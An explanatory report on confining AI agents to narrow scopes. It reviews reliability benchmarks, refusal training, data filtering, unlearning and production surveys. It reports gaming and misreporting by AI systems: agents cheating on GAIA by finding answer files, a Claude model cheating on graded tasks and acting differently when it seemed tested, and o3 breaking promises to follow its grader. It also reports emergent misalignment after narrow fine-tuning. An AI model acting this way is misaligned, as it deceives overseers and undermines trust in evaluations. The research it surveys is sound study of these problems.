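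The main objection to bounded deployment is that AI's economic value may come from automating work broadly. Suppose a product requires ten equally long tasks, done one after another. If bounded tools do two of them instantly, the other eight take as long as before, so output can rise by at most 25%. If AI does nine instantly, output can rise tenfold. Much of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks to be automated, which may be the open-ended ones that are hardest to confine to a scope. The example somewhat exaggerates the effect, because businesses can often reorganise their work to depend less on the slow tasks.

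One reply is that a society can automate broadly without giving any single system a broad scope. Aguirre suggests combining AI components with ordinary software so that the whole is general and capable while people can still monitor each part. Ten narrow systems could do the ten tasks. This would still lose some value where a job doesn't divide neatly. People would also have to check that errors don't pass from one system to the next, since ten systems that are each 99% reliable may complete the job only 90% of the time.

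Estimates of the value of broad automation can also be misleading if they leave out losses. In Srivastava's example, the widest scope has the highest net value even after subtracting expected losses, but the company still rejects it because the remaining risk is above its limit. The narrower versions keep around 80% of the value. Nobody knows whether that proportion is typical, and for a system with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the widest scope could easily have negative net value.

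Narrow use also adds testing costs, because each scope needs its own evidence. Srivastava's hypothetical trial of a refund recommender costs $80,000, so a company with 1,000 uses of similar complexity would spend $80 million on trials. A general system would be cheaper to approve only if evidence from one use applied to the others. Srivastava's rules allow evidence to carry over to some increases in volume, but never to greater authority or weaker human supervision.

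## Experiments on reliability in structured and open tasks

A retailer may know its refund agent's average error rate but not whether the agent would decide the same request the same way tomorrow, or whether it can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton team that includes Narayanan, measured these properties separately from accuracy.

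### Two benchmarks and fifteen models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that typically require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. It is the more open test because an agent can search almost anywhere. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. A simulated customer asks for a refund or a new flight, and the agent must use a fixed set of tools and follow a written policy. The grader compares the airline's database with the correct end result. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

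Each model attempted every task five times. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those in real customers' messages. In further runs, they made tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

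- Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task lead to the same outcome, by similar actions and at similar cost.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words a request differently.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how mild the breaches are.

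Each dimension has a score from 0 to 1, and overall reliability is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

### Consistency and the choice of scope

A task's score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at the task that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

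| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the task | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Suppose two refund agents each face ten kinds of request, and both are right 60% of the time. One always handles six kinds correctly and always fails on the other four, so it scores 1. The other handles each kind correctly in three attempts out of five, so it scores 0.04. The retailer can eliminate the first agent's errors by removing the four kinds it fails on from its scope. Narrowing the second agent's scope would not lower its error rate, because it is equally unreliable on every kind.

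An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2% of questions correct) and the least accurate (12.9%) both score 0.84. This is partly due to the formula, because an agent with overall accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 at an accuracy of 12.9% and zero at 50%. Consistency scores are therefore easiest to interpret for agents of similar accuracy.

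Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* corrects an error in the preprint of the study. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36. The preprint's figures therefore understate how consistent the agents were.

### Progress from 2024 to 2026

We can get an idea of the progress from the airline task scores in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

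| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Attempts with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so the table somewhat overstates the progress, but consistency still rose very little. A task with mixed results lowers the total by at most one point, so Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on at least seven of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on at least five. A difference that small could be due to chance.

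Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the airline tasks, the reliability gains look small partly because even the weakest models score about 0.7, which leaves little room to improve. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, overall reliability closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score, while accuracy closed 74%. The conclusion is better supported on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

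Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved much more. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, so GPT-5.5's confidence was off by 11 percentage points on average. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained models to be better calibrated. A simpler explanation for the airline tasks is that accuracy may have risen closer to a stated confidence that hardly changed. The team found all the agents overconfident on these tasks. If they were overconfident at every level, the scores imply an average stated confidence of about 88% for the two older models and 91% for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, however, one agent with an accuracy of 68.5% has a calibration score of 0.97. If it had always stated 90% confidence, it would have scored about 0.79.

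Models improved at following rules, with the share of attempts that broke a rule falling from 64% for Claude 3 Haiku to about 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a kind of error that a permission layer can limit.

### Whether structure explains the difference

Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 is also more reliable on the structured tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its overall reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the gap comes from consistency, where it scores 0.84 and 0.61. The choice of model also matters, since the most reliable agent on GAIA scores 0.85.

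In the experiments with reworded requests, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The structure of the airline tasks may explain the difference. Rabanser and colleagues reason that an airline request leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and each later step then builds on the misunderstanding.

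The team presents structure as only one possible explanation, because the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and in how the team ran them. The two tests also used different agent software and grading methods. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and vary only the tools and information available.

Open tasks also gave the agents more ways to cheat. The team found that agents could access a file containing the correct answers, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases went straight to copies of the answers online. The team closed these three routes before producing its final results. The agents had been able to do more than the researchers intended, even in a study designed to measure reliability.

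Agents can make many mistakes even in a structured role. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-support agents for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. Each model had a fixed set of tools and 150 tasks written by people experienced in such work. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the tasks.

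The weaker models misused tools, for example by entering "gold" as a customer number when looking for gold-tier customers. The stronger models more often misunderstood what people meant. One customer asked for a refund because their son had ordered something without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 found the message but did not classify it as a return. Another customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on the account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name.

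Restricting an agent's tools and records would not prevent such misunderstandings. The 40% figure is probably out of date, since GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks only four months later.

### Abstention and the share of cases answered

An agent that fails on particular kinds of request is manageable if someone can identify those requests. The agent could do this itself by declining to answer when its confidence is low. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues ranked each model's answers by the model's own confidence ratings and measured the accuracy of the most confident share.

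The benefit depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the refund agent would decide 20 of 100 requests wrongly:

| Policy | Requests the agent handles | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Pass on the 50 least confident, with uninformative ratings | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Pass on the 50 least confident, with fairly informative ratings | 50 | 5 | 10% |
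| Pass on the 20 least confident, with perfect ratings | 80 | 0 | 0% |

On GAIA, most models could modestly reduce their error rate by abstaining, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. On the airline tasks, most models did no better than the second row of the table. A retailer using them would pay employees to handle half the requests and still have the same error rate on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures. This is a problem for bounded deployment, because the structured setting made behaviour more consistent but left most agents without a useful ability to identify their own errors.

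An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish its failures from its successes. The relevant measure is discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the airline tasks, discrimination rose from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.5 failed only about a fifth of its attempts on 26 tasks, so its score depends on few failures. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and has fallen for some recent models.

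The experiment tested only one way of deciding when to abstain. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because ordinary customers of AI companies can always obtain them. A separate model could instead judge the record of each task, or developers could train a program to predict failures. The ratings would also have to come earlier, since the team asked for them after the task was over and the retailer needs them before any money is paid out.

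Another option is to run each request several times without paying and send it to an employee if the results differ. This would catch some of an inconsistent agent's errors but miss any error it repeats every time.

### The Remote Labor Index

Performance on open-ended work has risen much faster than consistency. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects from many sectors and measures the share in which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, roughly double the score of Claude Opus 4.8. Better software around the models may have contributed to these gains. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)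 reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A company that postponed a project in October 2025 could therefore start 13 months later with an agent that succeeds about sixteen times as often. This is a good reason to delay some purchases, but it gives little support to the resolve-first position. The index measures whether an agent completed a project, not whether it would do so again or could recognise its own failures. Consistency on the airline tasks rose by only about 0.07 between March 2024 and April 2026. At that rate, it would take about five more years to reach 1. Results from two models on 26 tasks are a weak basis for a forecast, but they don't suggest that the problem will soon disappear.

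The index also partly supports wider scopes, provided that someone checks the work. Suppose a company can hire a freelancer for $600 per project, or first spend $20 on an agent's attempt and $60 on an expert's check. If the attempt fails, the company hires the freelancer. Trying the agent first saves money if its success rate is above 80/600, or about 13%. An agent with a 2.5% success rate is not worth trying, one at 15.8% barely is, and one at 41.3% saves about $168 per project on average.

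Without the check, the company would deliver unsatisfactory work 59% of the time with the best of these agents. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own.

Success on freelance projects may not carry over to ordinary jobs either. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

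Fast progress therefore makes any fixed scope go out of date quickly, but it is not a reason to wait indefinitely or to widen scopes generally. A company that tests its agent once a year could be excluding work that a new model does well, or relying on test results for a model its supplier has already replaced. Retesting with each new model, and widening the scope first where work is easy to check, would deal with both problems.

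### Rare and severe failures

Neither benchmark is large enough to measure rare failures. If an agent completed all 26 airline tasks without a severe failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its severe failure rate would still be about 11%. Running each task five times does not provide 130 independent tests, because the repetitions cannot include unusual requests that are missing from the tasks. The same result on GAIA's 165 questions would give a limit of about 2%. By comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

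On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke rules a tenth as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its breaches were only slightly less severe on average. The study weights a low-severity breach at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. The average weight was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 committed only a handful of breaches, so its average is rough, but it suggests that outside limits such as a refund cap are still needed.

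The safety measurements also have weaknesses. The team used GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models in the study, to judge whether an agent had broken a rule and how serious the breach was. If GPT-4o misses a subtle kind of breach, agents that commit it will appear safe. The team also left out deliberate attacks, which random typos don't reproduce.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind several well-known AI failures before release. That is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures after the failures had happened. They also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying too early, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

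## Experiments on making a general model narrow

A permission layer limits what the refund agent can do with money, but the model behind it can still write poems or give medical advice to anyone who opens the shop's chat window. If developers could remove these abilities, the agent's scope would depend less on instructions and permissions. They have tried training models to refuse, filtering training data, removing knowledge after training, and building small models for one task.

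### Training a model to refuse

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give the example of shopping bots that offer coding advice. They took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and tried to make each one answer only chosen kinds of request, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They usually trained on 2,048 wanted requests and 2,048 unwanted ones. They then tested the models on new requests, including kinds of unwanted request left out of training.

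They compared these methods:

- Instructions tell the model to answer only certain topics and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, teaches it to give correct answers to wanted requests and the refusal to all others.
- Preference training shows the model a better and a worse reply to each request.
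- Circuit Breakers change the model's internal activity on unwanted requests until it no longer resembles the original, so the reply breaks down.
- A probe is a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and refuse everything else.

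| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds seen in training | Unwanted requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost stopped the model from complying with familiar kinds of unwanted requests, but it worked less well than plain instructions on new kinds. The model had apparently learned to refuse certain tasks, but not to refuse everything outside the six wanted ones. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked much better when the unwanted examples were more varied. Fine-tuning also raised the model's score on the wanted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46 out of 1, which the table doesn't show.

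The best method depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are off-topic in ways nobody foresaw. At the rates in the table, the probe would turn away about 180 genuine customers and let four or five of the off-topic messages through. Fine-tuning would turn away about 10 customers and let 36 through. A shop would probably prefer fine-tuning, because answering an off-topic request, such as one for a poem, costs it very little. With Circuit Breakers, the shop would need to replace the model's refusals, which typically repeat the same few words over and over.

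Yunis and colleagues found that they could set narrow limits, such as allowing only news summaries, and that most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. But when they tried to get around the limits, no method came close to perfect. Circuit Breakers and the probe generally resisted these attempts best. One possible reason is that fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity only near the end of a request, while Circuit Breakers changed it throughout.

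A model that has learned to refuse usually still has the ability it refuses to use, and the probe doesn't alter the model at all. Either method is good enough for keeping a shop assistant on topic, but offers weak protection if the ability is dangerous and someone is determined to reach it.

### Filtering the training data

A more thorough approach is to keep the model from ever learning the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), filtering this material from the data for only some of them.

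The filter started with a list of technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main training data. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

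The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading outside biology.

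The ignorance was also fairly durable. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training aimed at restoring the missing knowledge as models with the best existing safeguards did. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little training in absolute terms, and that collecting suitable data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker.

The filtered models still answered well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could find much of what it never learned, although a person who can use the same search tool may gain little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this in models that stay on a company's own servers. The company could train a model without the risky knowledge, then give approved researchers access to a database that contains it. This would limit who can use the knowledge, much as Anthropic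 limited who could use Mythos, but the model available to other users would never have learned it.

Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any text. If they are right, a supplier could sell the retailer a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses, but couldn't use filtering to produce one that never misleads customers.

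The experiment covered one subject and used small models that hadn't been trained as chatbots. It is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of facts with few drawbacks. It provides little evidence about an ability such as hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming, so it doesn't settle whether developers can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones in general.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

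Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from models they already have, a process called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues used Circuit Breakers as their main comparison. In ordinary tests, it suppressed risky biology knowledge about as well as filtering did.

The difference appeared when the team trained the models further. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breakers, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Circuit Breakers had evidently left the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

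Fine-tuning might restore dangerous knowledge by accident. Suppose a supplier removes dangerous virology knowledge from a model, and a retailer then fine-tunes the model on its own customer chats to handle refunds. The retailer might not notice that the knowledge has returned, because companies don't normally test refund agents on virology.

Filtering and Circuit Breakers can complement each other. Circuit Breakers made it harder for models to use risky information in a passage they were given, which filtering could not do. But no combination the team tested withstood every combined attack. The team also tried training models on documents containing false biology, hoping the errors would displace the facts. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them enough about the subject to guess well.

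### Small models for one task

Another option is to start with a small, single-purpose model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines both training such a model only on its task and cutting one out of a larger model.

The researchers studied the first way with an artificial puzzle. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and must classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. Four easy puzzles each used a different set of four positions, and one hard puzzle used all sixteen of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard puzzle alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

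The easy puzzles probably help because their answers are parts of the answer to the hard one. A network that can already solve the four easy puzzles only has to combine their answers, whereas a network that hasn't learned them has to discover a rule about sixteen positions all at once. If refund requests are similar, a model trained only on them might never learn to handle them well, because it would first need to learn language, dates and arithmetic from other material.

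Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is contrived. Narrow training works for some valuable tasks. Developers have trained self-driving cars without a huge collection of text, and AlphaFold is also purpose-built. The experiment suggests that narrow training will be hardest for tasks that build on many simpler skills. Most office work is probably in this group.

Cutting down a larger model avoids this problem because the large model has already been trained on broad data. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, by deleting parts of it, and then trained what remained on Python code. For a given final size, this approach needed much less data to reach the same performance than training a new model or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

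After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which casts doubt on how narrow the pruned models were. If the model had kept its Python skill in one place and its knowledge of history in another, careful deletion should have worked much better. The skills therefore seem to be spread across the whole network. The researchers also didn't test whether the pruned language models had lost their other abilities, so the experiment shows only that the models were smaller.

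Michaud and colleagues tested this in the puzzle networks. When they pruned a network to keep its skill at one hard puzzle, it often kept enough of its skill at another that a little training restored it. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, and then pruned it, it lost the second skill for good. This is encouraging, but a language model has far more skills to disentangle. The researchers say that strong narrow models should be possible if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, and could be much harder to build if its intelligence comes from a single shared method.

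### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

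In examples from *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the fine-tuned model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code by itself caused the effect. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

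Researchers have found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%.

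*Knowingly Wrong* describes several explanations, which fit together fairly well. One group of researchers found that different harmful datasets shift a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. Another group found an internal feature resembling a toxic character, whose strength predicts the misalignment and can be used to control it. A third finding is that training produces the broad change more easily than a narrow one. A model's training text contains many villains, so becoming a little more like them may be a smaller adjustment than learning to do harm only in code.

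Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training schedule that would give the narrow result, but found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also stress that models behave much worse on some questions than on others. A few spot checks could therefore easily miss the misalignment.

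Narrow training doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour because fine-tuning scores a model only on the training examples, not on what it does outside the task. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit 6,000 examples of insecure code, so a model following either rule gets the same score.

This could affect the retailer. Suppose it fine-tunes the agent on 6,000 old chats, and in many of them employees stalled customers who were owed money. The agent might learn to delay refunds, and the retailer might not notice. It might also give less honest answers about warranties or product safety, even though neither came up in the chats. Even harmless data can have odd effects. Some of the same researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and its answers began to include nineteenth-century views about women.

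The spread of training effects can also be useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, and training on health conversations alone improved its behaviour in other subjects. A retailer could benefit from a supplier's good training in the same way. But this training improves a general model's behaviour without confining it to a domain.

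In other cases, bad behaviour spreads to some situations but not others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. The limits of its misbehaviour depended on whether a situation looked like a test, and no deployment scope is defined that way.

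### Models that follow the grader

Qi's experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could score well because it does what its developers want, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

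Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

1. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They wrote a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
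4. They gave both copies the same task and measured whose preference each one followed.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which later turned out to be necessary for finishing its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
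|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader. It was very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would have been impressed.

The researchers found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the model had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

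The method was tested on models that the researchers knew had been trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified those trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The o3 results also come from unfinished versions of the model, and might have been different after safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or may occur only in certain training runs.

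A model can acquire such a habit without being rewarded for it directly. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 27% after one round and to more than 90% after ten. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulation, where a trait that played no part in the reward became more common because it tended to accompany successful actions.

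Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general mathematical framework for such changes. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that one such pressure, more varied reinforcement learning, makes models more likely to start seeking reward. In the toy model, even if reasoning about reward is rare at first, it dominates by the end of training if there is enough variety. For example, a trick that works on only one task gets 1,000 rounds of practice if all 1,000 rounds of training are on that task, but only 10 if they are spread evenly over 100 tasks. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 1,000 rounds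 either way, so variety gives it an advantage over such tricks.

If the hypothesis holds, it supports training systems for one task from the start. The retailer's fraud-scoring program would be unlikely to learn a concept of a grader, because the patterns in refund requests are enough for its task. It might still learn misleading patterns, but it would probably not behave differently when someone was checking.

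The refund agent would not get this benefit, because its model went through varied training before the retailer bought it. Further training on refunds alone might not remove a habit of pleasing the grader, since that habit would earn high scores on refunds too. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model what the grader rewards in that setting. The retailer could instead check a random sample of the agent's real refund decisions after they are made, so that nothing in a request shows whether anyone will check it.

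## Surveys of how organisations restrict AI agents

Companies that run AI agents rarely try to narrow the underlying model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use, and 14 of them used off-the-shelf models without further training. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it when the model changes. Instead, they mostly set limits on things such as the model's tools, its permissions and the number of steps it can take alone.

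### Agents in production

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered their data from April to November 2025. In interviews, they asked about 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in final pilots. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, but their main results use only the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

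| Survey result | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Built the agent to increase productivity | 80% | 66 |
| Agent mainly serves the company's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Agent runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether the agent's outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 |

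In the interviews, 16 of the 20 agents followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One agent that processes insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems.

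Pan and colleagues describe a paradox in which reliability is the main obstacle for people who build agents, yet agents with unsolved reliability problems are already in production, some with more than a million daily users. They explain that teams restrict the agents' environment and autonomy so that failures do little damage. Short runs also leave fewer steps for errors to accumulate. These teams have therefore deployed agents in bounded scopes rather than wait for a more reliable model.

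The survey is fairly weak evidence that reliability is the main obstacle. The 38% represents 11 of 29 people, and "core technical performance" also covers speed, computing costs and the ability to serve more users. The interviews are better evidence, because many of the teams described specific reliability problems, such as a lack of adequate tests or agents making more errors on complex tasks.

The other percentages are also rough. The 68% is about 41 of 60 systems. Even if these were a random sample of all agents in use, the true share could easily be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

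### An agent that can only read

One of the interviewed teams runs an agent that helps engineers deal with incidents, meaning failures in live software. The agent works like this:

1. It investigates the incident, sending simple subtasks to smaller models and difficult reasoning to more powerful ones.
2. It reaches the company's live systems only through "wrappers", which are simplified tools that the team built around the real ones. The wrappers hide how the real tools work.
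3. It can read information but can't change anything in the live systems.
4. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan of action.
5. An engineer reviews the report and carries out any repair.

An agent with read-only access cannot shut down a server, even if it misreads a log or someone plants a malicious instruction in one. This protection doesn't require anyone to understand why the model might fail. But the agent can still propose a harmful repair, and a tired engineer might carry it out. Read-only access also makes the agent less useful, since an engineer has to be available for even the simplest repair.

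Six of the 20 teams used read-only access as a security measure. Three used sandboxes, including one whose agent rewrites old code and tests it in a copy of the live system before anything is merged. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the team said the agent could bypass this limit when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Read-only access also does little to protect privacy. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An agent that can read a medical record may be able to repeat it to the wrong person. One team that handles such records relied partly on contracts that forbid the model's supplier from training on them.

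Many of the interviewed teams started with internal users, because employees can spot errors and the consequences are smaller. Many agents seem to move past this stage, as 15 of the 20 agents in the interviews already served outside companies. Agents for outside users tended to have stricter workflows, with a fixed set of documents to search and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

### Projects missing from the survey

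Pan and colleagues set out to study successful systems, so their results can't show that limits cause success. Suppose companies start 200 agent projects, 136 with tight limits and 64 with loose ones, and half of each group fail. A survey of the 100 projects that succeeded would find that 68% have tight limits, even though the limits made no difference. To detect a benefit, researchers would also need to know how common tight limits were among failed projects.

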